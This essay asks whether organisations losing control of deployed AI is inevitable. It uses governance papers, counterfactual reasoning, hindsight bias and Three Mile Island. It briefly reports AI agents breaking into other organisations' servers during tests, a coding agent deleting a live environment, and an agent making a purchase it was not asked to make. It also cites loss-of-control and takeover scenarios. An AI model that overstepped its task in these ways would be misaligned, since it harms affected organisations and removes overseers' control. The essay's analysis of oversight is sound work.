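# Is the loss of institutional control over AI deployment inevitable or avoidable?

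## What it means to lose institutional control, and what would make the loss inevitable

Institutional control over an AI system is the ability of identifiable people to decide, while it still matters, that the system must stop or work within tighter limits. Those people may work for a frontier developer, one of the companies that train the most capable general AI models, or for a bank, hospital or ministry that uses what a developer sells. These organisations increasingly run agents, AI systems that use tools such as a browser or a command line to pursue a task over many steps, and that can do a lot before anyone checks on them.

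In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its own AI had broken into the servers of Hugging Face, an AI startup, and Anthropic reported that three of its models had hacked into other organisations during tests. The Korea Times' *AI industry debate* reports that by September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was saying the industry should slow down. These events raise a question that people have long asked about reactors, aircraft and government departments. When an organisation loses control of a hazardous system, did competition, complexity and the habit of delegating make the loss inevitable, or could particular people have prevented it by deciding differently? The sensible response to an inevitable loss is to limit the damage in advance or not run the system at all, whereas an avoidable one calls for finding the decision responsible and changing it.

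### A switch that nobody is in a position to use

This section uses the definitions in *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026). Control means that identifiable people can detect a serious problem, challenge the decision behind it and interrupt the action while doing so can still change the outcome, and that they answer for it if they fail to. The paper distinguishes between technical and institutional control. Technical control is whether anyone can in fact monitor, constrain or stop the machine. Institutional control is whether any of the people around it has the information, authority, independence and time to decide that someone should do so.

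A hypothetical case shows how an organization can keep technical control of an AI system but lose institutional control. An electricity supplier runs an agent that reviews overdue accounts each night and orders disconnections. An engineer can revoke its credentials in under a minute, so technical control is intact, but the engineer's screen shows only whether the software is running. The complaints desk hears from families who paid their bills and lost power anyway, but it has no authority to stop the agent. The head of collections has that authority, but her bonus depends on the debt the agent recovers. The risk committee above her meets once a month, while the agent processes four hundred accounts a night. No one at the supplier meets all the conditions for stopping the agent in time, which are knowing about the errors, having the authority to act, having no incentive to ignore the problem,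 and being able to act before the next batch goes out.

Institutional control depends on technical control, since even a person with full authority can't stop a system that nobody can see into or shut down. Rosenbacke and colleagues state that their paper assumes containment, monitoring and reliable shutdown. When a system acts faster than any person can respond, they treat letting it run as a decision to give up control, which people should make in advance or not at all.

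They want every builder, funder, regulator and user of these systems to answer three questions in public:

1. Which people inside the organisation have the power to refuse, and who is answerable if it goes ahead?
2. Which outsiders review that decision, and what powers do they have if they object?
3. What becomes of checking once AI systems help to build their successors too quickly for people to review them?

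An answer counts only if it includes a named person, a date, a number that somebody else can measure, and a stop that someone has used or tested (or an admission that nobody has). By that standard, most frontier developers do badly on outside checks, because in the paper's account outsiders can ask, warn or publish but can't stop anything. Three of the four authors disclose that they work on tools for reviewing decisions, so the emphasis on written decision records in their remedies is unsurprising, but the definitions don't depend on those remedies.

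*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control more broadly, as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By this definition, control is always relative to who holds it and at what level, and people can lose it without any machine gaining it. At the electricity supplier, the collections department is getting exactly what it wants, but the company has lost control over which customers it cuts off, even though the agent hasn't seized control.

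*Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) describes how an organisation can drift into that position, drawing on the literature and on interviews with 14 practitioners in security, intelligence and AI safety. It reports that as agents prove useful, operators read the outputs less critically, lose track of what the agents have already done, and gradually transfer authority they never intended to give. It also cites a December 2025 incident at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, in which a coding agent assigned a routine bug fix deleted and rebuilt the live environment, causing a 13-hour outage. The paper rightly presents its framework as exploratory. Delegating authority doesn't necessarily mean losing control, since, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out, people who delegate may keep effective decision rights, the option of replacing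 the system, and institutions able to revise the arrangement. Anyone who claims that control is permanently lost has to show that these are gone too.

### Degrees of loss, and where deployment begins

Most writing on "loss of control" is about larger disasters than wrongful disconnections. For *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) reviewed 130 works for the AI safety organisation Apollo Research. They found 40 scenarios of lost control and judged 12 of them concrete enough to estimate their economic cost. They sorted the results into three degrees of lost control, based on severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm).

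*Deviation* covers events that cause some harm and are easy to contain, such as when OpenAI's agent Operator made a purchase after the user had asked it only to find the cheapest option. *Bounded loss of control* means great damage that people can contain, perhaps with great effort and expense. In one scenario from the literature, an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure, hospitals and ports barely function, and recovery takes a long time even after people pull the systems offline. *Strict loss of control* means maximal, permanent harm, such as human extinction. Of the 12 priced scenarios, eight are bounded and four are strict.

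Stix and colleagues separate deviation from loss of control proper at roughly $1.4 billion of economic damage, a figure they take from a 2011 US government risk assessment and adjust for inflation. They warn that none of their boundaries is exact. Another weakness is that they use the same damage estimate for severity and persistence, so the two axes measure the same thing.

For a study of institutions, the more important limit is that this scale measures harm, not whether anybody was able to say no. The electricity supplier would score as a deviation even though its institutional control is gone entirely. Smaller institutional failures have already happened, so claims about them can rest on records. The evidence at the upper end of the scale is thin. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) finds only "weak plausibility" for most of the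 components of a loss-of-control scenario, and the 2026 International AI Safety Report, as The Korea Times quotes it, calls the risk's likelihood, nature and timing "unusually ambiguous". A claim that strict loss is inevitable therefore has to rest on argument.

Deployment here means any running of an AI system with access to real tools, data or decisions, including use inside the company that built it. This is broader than the ordinary sense, which suggests a product launch. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on internal deployment, found that in most cases the word "deploy" can cover more than public or commercial release, and that some definitions explicitly include internal use. Developers also tend to be the first users of their own systems. According to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025), Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 all appear to have been in internal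 use before their public release.

Outsiders see little of how developers use AI internally. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) describes developers increasingly using their most capable models to automate AI research, with limited external oversight. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI have begun to require periodic private reports. A definition of deployment limited to public release would exclude the break-in at Hugging Face, because the agents involved were running in OpenAI's internal evaluations.

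### Three claims that hide in the word "inevitable"

People who call a failure inevitable may mean that some failure of that kind was bound to happen eventually, that this particular failure would have happened whatever anyone decided, or only that it looks inevitable in hindsight. Evidence for one of these claims often doesn't support the others.

Stix and colleagues give a careful version of the sooner-or-later claim. They expect commercial and strategic pressure to put very capable systems into sensitive places with wide permissions, until society reaches what they call a state of vulnerability, in which a single malfunction could set off a loss of control. From then on, they argue, every deployment carries a risk of such a malfunction. It could come from misalignment, meaning that the system's goals differ from those its makers intended, or from an ordinary fault, and nobody can prove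 in advance that a complex system has no faults.

The arithmetic behind the image is simple. If each of *n* deployments has an independent chance *p* of going badly wrong, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Suppose the electricity supplier runs 300 agents and each has a 1 per cent chance of a serious failure in a given year. The chance of getting through the year without one is 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5 per cent. Failure somewhere is close to certain. (If the agents share an underlying model their faults will tend to coincide, so clean years become more common and bad years worse.)

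But the formula gives near-certainty only if *p* stays constant. Suppose the supplier learns from each deployment and halves the risk every time, from 1 per cent to 0.5, then 0.25, and so on. The total chance of failure then stays below 2 per cent however many deployments follow, even though the risk never reaches zero. Failure is inevitable in the long run only if the risk stops falling or falls too slowly, which depends partly on what people decide to do about it. Stix and colleagues doubt that the pressures will allow enough restraint, though they say the outcome is "not yet set in stone".

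One failure at the supplier shows the difference. On a Monday in March, the complaints desk sends the head of collections forty names and tells her the agent is reading a payments file that arrives a day late. She could pause the agent and have the file fixed by evening, but she leaves the decision to the committee. On Thursday the agent cuts off power to the home of a man who depends on an electric ventilator. It was nearly certain that some agent at the company would fail badly that year, but this failure was avoidable because she could have prevented it with the information she already had. Avoiding it required fixing the file as well as pausing the agent. If she had paused the agent for a week and restarted it with the same late file, she would only have postponed the harm.

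Afterwards, an investigator reads the Monday message and finds it hard to believe that anyone could have missed what was coming. Psychologists call this hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable once it is known. The investigator doesn't have the dozens of similar messages about other agents that led to nothing, because nobody investigates those. Scholarship on disasters has the same problem. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) concede that the full evidence for their theory exists only after the failure it predicts. They chose their historical cases for the quality of the records, and say that the cases establish how the dynamics work but not how often they end in failure, which anyone claiming that failure will come sooner or later would need to know.

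### Structures are decisions too

A structural cause is a lasting condition, such as competition or the division of labour, that pushes many different decision-makers the same way. The bonus at the electricity supplier is one, because anyone who replaced the head of collections would feel the same pressure. Individuals still matter, since somebody designed the bonus and some successors would have stopped the agent on Monday despite it.

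The view that losing institutional control is inevitable resembles technological determinism, which holds that technology develops by its own logic and society follows. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) grants that this way of thinking helps identify hard limits on what can happen. But it argues that institutions and interests help shape the course of events, so an analyst who leaves them out will miss the points where that course could change.

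People in banking have remade a structure from inside it, as Rosenbacke and colleagues recount. Before the United States had a central bank, the New York clearing house, an association of banks, examined its members when rumours spread, published what it found, and suspended or expelled those that failed. Laws later replaced this arrangement. Banking also shows that a good structure doesn't guarantee a good outcome. FINMA, the Swiss supervisor, had broad powers over Credit Suisse and used many of them, but never the strongest, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023.

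Whether a loss of control is inevitable depends on who could prevent it and when. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that a release is the last of potentially hundreds of decisions, and earlier ones, such as which evaluations the company ran or which incidents it classed as minor, can make it inevitable. The staff on duty the night of a failure may be unable to prevent it, even if the board could easily have done so a year earlier. Several companies or a legislature might also be able to prevent a loss of control that no single company can avoid under competition.

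For the same reason, the answer for one event can differ from the answer for a whole class of events. The supplier's failure on Thursday was avoidable, even though some failure that year was nearly certain. A single event can also be unavoidable when most failures like it are preventable. If an agent does all its damage in four minutes at two in the morning, nobody on shift could stop it, but a cap on disconnections per hour, fixed in advance, would prevent nearly all such failures. Judging a single event requires knowing who knew what, and when, while judging a class requires many events, including near misses, and the AI record is still short. *Deviant Machines* (2026) argues that one episode each in the cyber evaluations at OpenAI, Anthropic and a third organisation can't show normalization of deviance, the sociological term for the repeated acceptance of small departures from a safety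 norm.

### Predisposed to drift, or giving control away

Emilio Barkett of Columbia University and his three co-authors make the structural argument most directly: frontier developers are predisposed to drift towards failure whatever their systems can do, even if no one intends harm. They name four mechanisms. Production pressure makes safety work seem like an obstacle, until those who urge caution have to prove that a release is dangerous. People then treat each release that passes without disaster as evidence that the next will be safe, though it doesn't prove that. Hierarchy and the division of labour keep warnings from the people who could act on them (they call this structural secrecy). Finally, oversight loses its independence, which happens easily where developers write, run and enforce their own tests.

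According to the argument, a company can complete every safety process it has and still drift, because the drift happens through those processes. In all three historical disasters studied, people raised concerns through the proper channels, and managers followed proper procedures when they overruled them.

Barkett and colleagues do not claim that the loss of control is inevitable. They want to describe the pattern while people can still interrupt it, and they recommend safety teams with a separate reporting line and the power to halt deployment, which managers under pressure to ship could not override. They also acknowledge that "consistency is not proof". Safety researchers have left the developers and the developers have revised their safety policies, but these events are as consistent with organisations learning under difficult conditions as they are with normalization.

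The structural view has stronger forms. In his 1984 theory of normal accidents, Charles Perrow argued that the design of some complex systems makes failure inevitable, and writers on gradual disempowerment expect competition to remove people from decisions altogether. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) finds determinism in several camps: the Machine Intelligence Research Institute foresees catastrophe unless governments halt AI development, the investor Marc Andreessen has faith that markets will deliver progress, and the DAIR institute expects present institutions to steer AI towards reinforcing existing hierarchies.

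Rosenbacke and colleagues, by contrast, hold that organisations give control away "one delegation at a time", rather than AI taking it. They see even the gap between how fast developers build and how fast anyone can check as a choice, because companies have decided not to spend the time that checking takes. But they accept much of the structural argument. Each company can slow only itself, they write, and one that pauses alone may lose its place at the frontier without making the world safer. They insist that a company can still start by itself, by publishing who holds the power to stop what, though this is only a choice to disclose. They admit that a binding stop puts the first company to adopt it at a disadvantage, and they leave it to a contract that several developers would sign together.

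Both sides agree that the pressures are real and that people can change the arrangements that transmit them. They disagree about what happens when somebody inside the organisation objects. If Barkett and colleagues are right, the objection will usually go through the proper procedure and fail, and a different person in the same position would have made little difference. Rosenbacke and colleagues expect the outcome to change if a named person has a tested power to stop the system and something to lose by not using it.

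## How to tell an inevitable failure from an avoidable one

Barkett and colleagues and Rosenbacke and colleagues disagree about what would have happened if a different person had been in charge, or if the same person had held more power. Nobody can observe that, so researchers in several fields study such questions indirectly. They suppose one decision had been different and trace the consequences, estimate how likely the outcome was at each earlier date, compare institutions that failed with similar ones that didn't, run the same process many times from the same starting point, or write down what each theory predicts before the results come in. Some of these methods tend to make a failure look more inevitable than it was and others make it look less so, so it helps to use more than one.

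### Changing one decision

A counterfactual is a claim about what would have happened had something been different. To test whether a failure was avoidable, an analyst changes one decision as little as possible and traces the consequences to see whether the failure still happens. If it doesn't, the analyst looks for a backup cause, which would have produced the same failure even with the first cause blocked.

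If the head of collections at the electricity supplier had paused the agent on Monday and had the payments file fixed, the man with the ventilator wouldn't have been cut off on Thursday, so the failure seems avoidable. But if the supplier also used a contractor whose software worked from its own old copy of that file, the contractor would have cut him off on Friday, and her pause would have delayed the disconnection by only a day. In that case, the failure was avoidable only if somebody could also have stopped the contractor.

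In *Counterfactuals, Causal Inference, and Historical Analysis*, Levy (2015) uses the term "redirecting counterfactual" for a development that returns events to their original course. Historians often name the 1965 Vietcong attack on the American base at Pleiku as a cause of US escalation in Vietnam. The national security adviser McGeorge Bundy compared such attacks to streetcars, since anyone who missed one could expect another soon. A redirecting development can happen by chance, but people who want the original outcome can also bring it about. The political scientist Richard Ned Lebow argues that if Archduke Franz Ferdinand had survived in 1914, Russia's growing strength would have forced Germany to adopt a defensive strategy by 1917, making a world war much less likely. Levy replies that German leaders could foresee this too, and had every reason to fight before it happened.

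Critics complain that anyone can invent a counterfactual to suit a favourite theory. To make that harder, Tetlock and Belkin (1996), in *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics*, proposed six criteria:

1. **Clarity.** The analyst specifies what changes and which outcome should change with it. "She pauses the agent on Monday and nobody wrongly loses power that week" is clear, while "the company takes safety seriously" isn't.
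2. **Logical consistency.** The assumptions that connect the change to the outcome must be compatible with each other and with the change. Tetlock and Belkin call this cotenability.
3. **Historical consistency.** The change should alter as few well-established facts as possible (the "minimal-rewrite" rule).
4. **Theoretical consistency.** The connecting assumptions should agree with well-established theory.
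5. **Statistical consistency.** They should also agree with well-established statistical generalisations.
6. **Projectability.** They should have implications that somebody can check against other, real cases.

A well-known argument in economic history fails the second criterion. Robert Fogel estimated how the American economy would have grown without railways, and assumed that inventors would have developed the car earlier as a substitute. The philosopher Jon Elster objected that the technology needed for cars would also have made railways possible, so Fogel's assumption undermined his premise of an economy without railways.

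The minimal-rewrite rule matters most for judging institutions. Levy holds that the closer people came to making another choice, the smaller the rewrite. If leaders overlooked an option because a message got lost in an office that usually works well, restoring that option changes very little. If they neglected it because they expected its drawbacks to outweigh its benefits, restoring it is a large change, since the same people with the same incentives would probably neglect it again. So an analyst who imagines the head of collections pausing the agent should show that she nearly did, or that she had paused it before. Otherwise the analyst also has to imagine that her bonus was different, and the test is no longer about one decision. The claim that the company could have delayed the release is similarly weak if the board considered a delay and thought it would ruin the company.

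Virmajoki (2020) objects in *Squeezing Water out of Stones. On Historical Counterfactuals* that the rule isn't universal. If changing one thing would have changed another, the first explains the second, however far-fetched the change. This seems right, and it separates two findings that inquiries tend to confuse. Imagining the company without the bonus might show that the bonus caused the failure, but it wouldn't show that the company ever came close to removing it. The failure would be contingent, or dependent on choices that could easily have gone otherwise, only if the company had come close.

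Another rough way to judge whether a failure was inevitable is to work backwards from the outcome and ask what would have had to be different to avoid it. The historian Paul Schroeder asked this about the First World War and concluded that the necessary changes were too many and too hard to make. This method works even when no single decision stands out. A failure that one phone call would have prevented is further from inevitable than one that only a new regulator, a new pay scheme and a different chief executive together would have prevented.

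A counterfactual can suggest that an outcome was inevitable as well as that it was avoidable, although historians who stress contingency like the method and structuralists often distrust it. Al Gore lost the 2000 US election by so little that imagining him as president requires changing very little history. Frank Harvey examined Gore's beliefs, his likely advisers, public opinion and the faulty intelligence, and concluded that Gore would probably have invaded Iraq too. As Levy points out, a change that could easily have happened doesn't have to lead to a different result.

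The test is least reliable over long stretches of time. If a story about an alternative past has four steps and each is 80 per cent likely given the one before, the whole story is only 41 per cent likely (0.8⁴). Adding vivid detail makes such a story less probable, even though people find it more convincing. Nobody can observe the later steps, so analysts have to infer them from theory, and Tetlock and Belkin themselves worried that each school of thought would produce counterfactuals that supported its own views. Virmajoki settles for describing the pasts that each theory allows. That is reasonable for a historian, but an inquiry that has to decide whether somebody could have prevented a death needs some way to choose between the theories' accounts.

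### How likely the failure was at each date

Another method is to estimate how likely the failure was at several dates, using only what had happened by then. Plotted against time, these estimates form an inevitability curve. For the supplier, an analyst might put the chance of a wrongful disconnection that week at 5 per cent on Sunday, 40 per cent on Monday evening after the head of collections had referred the matter upwards, and 98 per cent on Thursday night with the batch running and nobody on shift. The steep rise on Monday points to the decision that mattered most. The curve also shows when the failure became all but inevitable, which in this case was by Thursday night.

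On any date, the estimated chances of the failure and of everything else must add up to 100 per cent. Experts find this hard. In *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws*, Tetlock and Lebow (2001) asked specialists in world politics about the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union came close to war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. For each day of the crisis, the specialists estimated the chance of a peaceful ending and the chance of a more violent one.

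When the experts judged the violent endings as a single category, their estimates for peace and violence added up to only a little over 100 per cent. Tetlock and Lebow also had them judge the violent endings in pieces, according to whether the fighting stayed local or spread, how many people died, and whether anyone used nuclear weapons. The estimates for these pieces added up to much more than the estimate for the single category, and adding the estimate for peace brought the total to well over 100 per cent. The experts had spent longer imagining how things could have gone wrong but had learned no new facts about 1962.

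Experts who preferred simple, general explanations were quicker to dismiss the idea that history had nearly turned out differently. Those more comfortable with ambiguity were more willing to consider alternatives, but gave too much probability to too many of them. An inquiry can make the same mistake by listing fifteen points at which somebody might have stopped a failure and giving each a modest chance of success, which makes the failure seem very easy to avoid. One remedy is to list, in equal detail, the ways the failure could have happened anyway.

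Hindsight can make a failure look more inevitable than it was. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff measured this effect in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a 1975 paper later reprinted in a medical journal (Fischhoff, 2003). Students read a short account of an 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. One group estimated the chances of four outcomes without knowing how the war ended. Four other groups made the same estimates after Fischhoff told each group that a different outcome was the true one.

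On average, students who were not told the outcome gave a British victory a 34 per cent chance and a Gurkha victory 21 per cent. Those told that the British had won gave a British victory 57 per cent, and those told that the Gurkhas had won gave a Gurkha victory 38 per cent. At least one of these groups had been told something false, so the shift came from the report rather than from insight into the war. The report also changed which facts in the account seemed relevant, and the students were largely unaware of its effect.

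Hindsight bias is less uniform than its fame suggests. FORRT's replication atlas entry, *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, lists three attempts to repeat Fischhoff's work, of which one, with 890 participants in its first study, succeeded and two failed. How researchers word the question seems to matter. In *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, participants gave the true outcome a 59 per cent chance when answering with hindsight, then 49 per cent when told to answer as if they did not know it. Participants in *Older and younger adults’ hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes* found events less inevitable and less foreseeable once they knew the outcome, but they misremembered their earlier expectations as closer to the outcome than they had been.

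Nobody can correct for hindsight by subtracting a fixed number of points. Misremembering is the bigger problem for inquiries, because they rely on witnesses to say what they expected at the time. Forecasts, risk registers and messages from before the event are better evidence, provided the analyst also reads the ones that warned of disasters that never happened.

Levy reports that thinking through alternative histories partly corrects hindsight bias. Tetlock and Lebow show what can happen when people take this too far. An inevitability curve is therefore more reliable for showing when an outcome became more likely than for giving exact percentages.

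### Looking at institutions that didn't fail

A third approach compares the institution that failed with a real one that did not, rather than with an imaginary alternative. If the two were alike in every respect but one, that difference is the likely cause. In the nineteenth century, John Stuart Mill called this the method of difference. For the supplier, the ideal comparison would be another electricity company with the same agent, the same late file and the same bonus, but with an engineer who had the authority to stop disconnections. If that company noticed the errors and stopped in time, there would be good reason to think the engineer's authority made the difference.

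Much writing on disasters looks only at failures. Suppose 120 companies run agents like the supplier's. A hundred are under heavy production pressure, and ten of these have a serious failure. Of the 20 companies without such pressure, two fail. An investigator who studies the 12 failures finds pressure in ten of them and blames it. But one company in ten failed in both groups, so in this example the pressure made no difference. (With other numbers it could have made a large one. The failures alone can't tell the investigator which.)

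This is hard to correct because organisations that haven't failed rarely release their internal records. Barkett and colleagues also cite a review of 33 studies that found the same dynamics in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and railways. They take this as a sign that the dynamics are built into organisations that manage risk under competitive pressure. That may be true, but the more widespread the dynamics are, the less they explain by themselves why one organisation failed and a similar one didn't.

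When one institution fails and a similar one doesn't, the second may have been lucky. An institution with a 26 per cent chance of a serious failure each year still has a 5 per cent chance of avoiding one for ten years (0.74¹⁰), so a decade without failure doesn't rule out a fairly high risk. It is better to compare many institution-years and to look for signs of control that don't depend on luck, such as whether anyone has used the power to stop the system and what happened to them afterwards.

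Events decided by chance can also help tell an inevitable failure from an avoidable one. Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken, whose work Levy describes, studied whether individual leaders affect history by comparing assassination attempts that succeeded with attempts that failed. They reasoned that chance largely decides whether a bullet hits, whereas leaders' deaths in general often have causes that also affect the country. Only the successful attempts changed the likelihood of war and of institutional change. The equivalent for AI would be a set of near misses in which chance, such as who happened to be on call, decided whether a warning reached a person with authority.

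Comparing two closely matched institutions can still mislead, because institutions learn from each other. If one supplier's failure makes the news and a second supplier then fixes its payments file, the second is safer partly because the first failed. Anyone who treats the two as independent will give too much credit to the second supplier's own arrangements.

### Running it again

The most direct way to tell whether an outcome was inevitable would be to start over many times and see how often it happened again. Biologists can do something close to this. In 1988 Richard Lenski started 12 populations of the bacterium *E. coli* from the same ancestral strain and kept them in identical conditions. His laboratory froze samples every 500 generations. The bacteria lived on a small amount of glucose, in a liquid that also contained citrate, which *E. coli* normally can't use as food when oxygen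 is present. All 12 populations evolved to grow faster than their ancestor, but only one had evolved to feed on citrate by about generation 31,500.

That one success may have come from a very rare mutation that could have occurred in any population at any time, or earlier changes in this population may have made the final step possible. Blount, Borland and Lenski tested these explanations by thawing frozen samples from different points in the population's past and letting them evolve again (*Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation in an experimental population of Escherichia coli*, 2008). In the first experiment, 4 of 72 restarted populations evolved the ability to use citrate. Across all the experiments, the ability appeared only in bacteria descended from samples of generation 20,000 or later.

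This supports the second explanation, and amounts to an inevitability curve that the researchers measured rather than estimated. Citrate use was extremely unlikely for the first 20,000 generations, then became possible but remained rare. The change that raised the odds came thousands of generations before any visible result. Faster growth, by contrast, appeared in every population, so the same experiment produced both a close to inevitable outcome and a highly contingent one.

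*Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) did something similar with people. On a website, 14,341 visitors could listen to 48 songs by little-known bands, rate them, and download any they liked. Some visitors chose without information about other listeners, and their choices gave a measure of each song's appeal. The rest entered one of eight separate "worlds", where they could see how often earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song. Every world had the same songs and started with all download counts at zero.

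The worlds produced different hits. One song, "Lockdown" by the band 52metro, ranked 26th among visitors who chose independently, but came first in one world and 40th in another. The best songs rarely did very badly and the worst rarely did very well, but almost any other result was possible. When the researchers made popularity more prominent by listing songs in order of downloads, the gap between hits and flops widened and it became harder to predict which songs would be hits. The visible download count, a structural condition, thus made large hits more certain but made each song's success depend more on luck. If competition between companies works similarly, it could make a serious failure at some company very likely without determining which one.

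A music website can't show whether the loss of institutional control works that way. Its participants had little to lose and couldn't change the rules of the market, whereas a regulator or a group of companies sometimes can. A small number of runs can also miss possible outcomes. An outcome with a 10 per cent chance in each run has a 43 per cent chance of never appearing in eight runs (0.9⁸). Nobody can return institutions to an earlier state and rerun events, so the nearest substitutes are computer simulations and wargames, whose results depend on the rules their designers wrote.

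### Predictions made in advance

Any theory can explain a failure after the event. Tetlock (1998), in *Close-call counterfactuals and belief-system defenses*, found that experts rejected claims that history had nearly gone another way when those claims threatened their view of the past. When one of their own forecasts failed, they made the same kind of claim, saying that the predicted outcome had nearly happened. Experts who strongly preferred simple, settled answers were especially prone to this. Stating predictions beforehand leaves much less room for such defences, as long as forecasters specify what counts as a failure, which institutions are included and when the period ends.

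Suppose five hospitals adopt similar AI agents to schedule surgery. According to a structural theory, each hospital has an 80 per cent chance of losing institutional control within three years, because all of them are short of staff and under pressure to cut waiting lists. According to a contingent theory, the result depends mostly on local decisions, and the chance is 30 per cent. Both theories allow for some failures and some successes, so one hospital's result can't prove either theory, but a failure makes the structural theory more likely and a success makes it less likely.

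A failure is 0.8 ÷ 0.3, or about 2.7, times as likely if the structural theory is right. A hospital that keeps control is 0.7 ÷ 0.2, or 3.5, times as likely if the contingent theory is right. If the results are independent, the combined odds come from multiplying by 2.7 for every failure and dividing by 3.5 for every success. Four failures and one success give

(0.8⁴ × 0.2) ÷ (0.3⁴ × 0.7) ≈ 14,

so the evidence favours the structural theory by about 14 to 1. Someone who had begun by thinking the contingent theory three times as likely as the structural one should now favour the structural theory by nearly 5 to 1.

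The number of independent failures can matter more than the total number. Suppose the four hospitals failed because of the same faulty update from the same vendor. If they count as one failure, alongside one success, the ratio becomes (0.8 × 0.2) ÷ (0.3 × 0.7), or about 0.8 to 1, which slightly favours the contingent theory. Most real cases lie between one shared failure and four independent ones. If the four failures are worth two independent ones, the ratio is about 2 to 1, and if they are worth three, it is a little over 5 to 1.

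The arithmetic doesn't determine how to count the four hospital failures. The faulty update might be one engineer's mistake, in which case the four failures are a single accident. But perhaps the hospitals all used that vendor because it was the only one in the market, and none of them had the staff to check its updates. Their dependence on the vendor would then be a structural cause, and a structural theory that had predicted it in advance would deserve some credit. The evidence would still come from only one market, and getting more would require looking at hospitals in another country with several vendors.

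The two probabilities also need justification. A theorist who chooses 80 per cent after seeing four failures out of five has predicted nothing. Structural theories of AI risk rarely give such numbers, though some imply a direction. *Why do we need social singularity?* argues that two prominent accounts of gradual disempowerment include only feedback that makes the risks worse, and depict a society that slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. If so, effective resistance would count against those accounts. Barkett and colleagues propose a directional test of whether companies revise their safety policies in response to new safety information or to competitors.

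Incidents at frontier developers are especially hard to count as independent evidence, because there are only a handful of these developers, and they face the same rivals and build similar systems. If three of them have the same kind of incident in one summer, that could be three separate pieces of evidence for a structural theory or only one. To tell which, investigators need to find out who made which decision in each incident and whether they were copying somebody else.

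## Three Mile Island and nuclear weapons: are accidents in complex systems inevitable?

The argument over whether complex systems must fail is older than modern AI, and much of it started with a nuclear accident. On 28 March 1979, a reactor at the Three Mile Island power station, near Middletown, Pennsylvania, lost cooling water, which badly damaged its fuel. Investigators largely agree on what happened in the control room but disagree about whether anyone could have prevented it. The sociologist Charles Perrow used the accident to argue that nobody can prevent such accidents in systems of this kind.

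### How a stuck valve damaged a reactor

The reactor at Three Mile Island pumped water around a loop and past uranium fuel, which heated it. High pressure kept the water from boiling. The fuel stays dangerously hot even after a shutdown, so water has to keep covering it. Operators judged whether the loop was full from the water level in the pressuriser, a connected tank that held water with a cushion of steam above it. A relief valve on the pressuriser would open if the pressure rose too high and close once it fell.

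The accident began at 4 a.m. in a separate water system that carried heat away to the turbine. *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (Perrow, 1981) traces it to a faulty valve that let water into equipment where it didn't belong. The backup water supply didn't help at first because somebody had left two of its valves closed after a routine test. In this design, the steam generators, which draw heat out of the reactor loop, can boil dry in two or three minutes. Pressure in the loop rose, the relief valve opened as it should, and the reactor shut down. Then the relief valve stuck open, and cooling water began to escape through it.

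The control panel showed that the valve was closed. The same valve had failed once before, and the utility had responded by adding a cheap indicator. It showed whether the control system had signaled the valve to close, not whether the valve had closed.

Emergency pumps came on automatically and forced more water into the loop. The operators saw the water level in the pressuriser rising and worried that it would fill completely, which they called "going solid". Because that can damage the plant and keep it out of service for a long time, they cut the emergency cooling to about half. But the loop was losing water, and the pressure around the fuel had dropped so far that the remaining water was turning to steam. According to the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979), the instruments displayed temperature and pressure, but none directly showed that the combination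 meant boiling.

The operators had other clues but explained them away. The pipe below the relief valve was hot, but the valve had been leaking for weeks, so a high reading there looked normal. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Accidents* records that about 32 minutes in, sensors at the core showed water above 700°F, the top of their range, and the staff blamed faulty sensors. Six minutes later the operators switched off pumps that had been clearing water from the floor of the reactor building for nearly half an hour, without asking where the water was coming from. More than 100 alarms had gone off in the first few minutes, and at one point the computer printing the plant's data was an hour and a half behind.

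The leak stopped when the staff closed a second valve, the block valve, in the same line. According to the National Academies, the water rose slowly over the next half hour, and most of the heating of the core was probably over. The Commission found that the radiation released would have a negligible effect on anyone's physical health, and that the main harm to the public was severe but short-lived mental stress. It estimated the cost at $1 billion to $2 billion, even if the reactor could run again.

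### Perrow's argument

The reactor's manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, said that one valve had failed and that the operators had then made a trivial event serious by not following procedure. Perrow thought that companies prefer such explanations because they make an accident sound fixable. In his later book, he wrote, "The system caused the accident, not the operators" (quoted in Understanding Society's *High reliability organizations*, 2019).

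Perrow's theory rests on two properties of a system. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, define them this way:

- **Interactive complexity** is the potential for parts of a system to affect each other in ways that nobody planned, and that people can't see or can't immediately understand.
- **Tight coupling** means that the parts depend on each other closely, so that a change in one quickly changes the others. There is little slack and little time to intervene.

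Complexity makes an accident hard to understand, and tight coupling lets it get worse before anyone understands it. At Three Mile Island, a stuck valve, a misleading indicator, an old leak and a rule about the pressuriser were each minor, but together they led trained people to do the wrong thing for reasons that made sense at the time. Perrow called such accidents "normal" because he thought they follow from how the system is built, not because he thought they were frequent.

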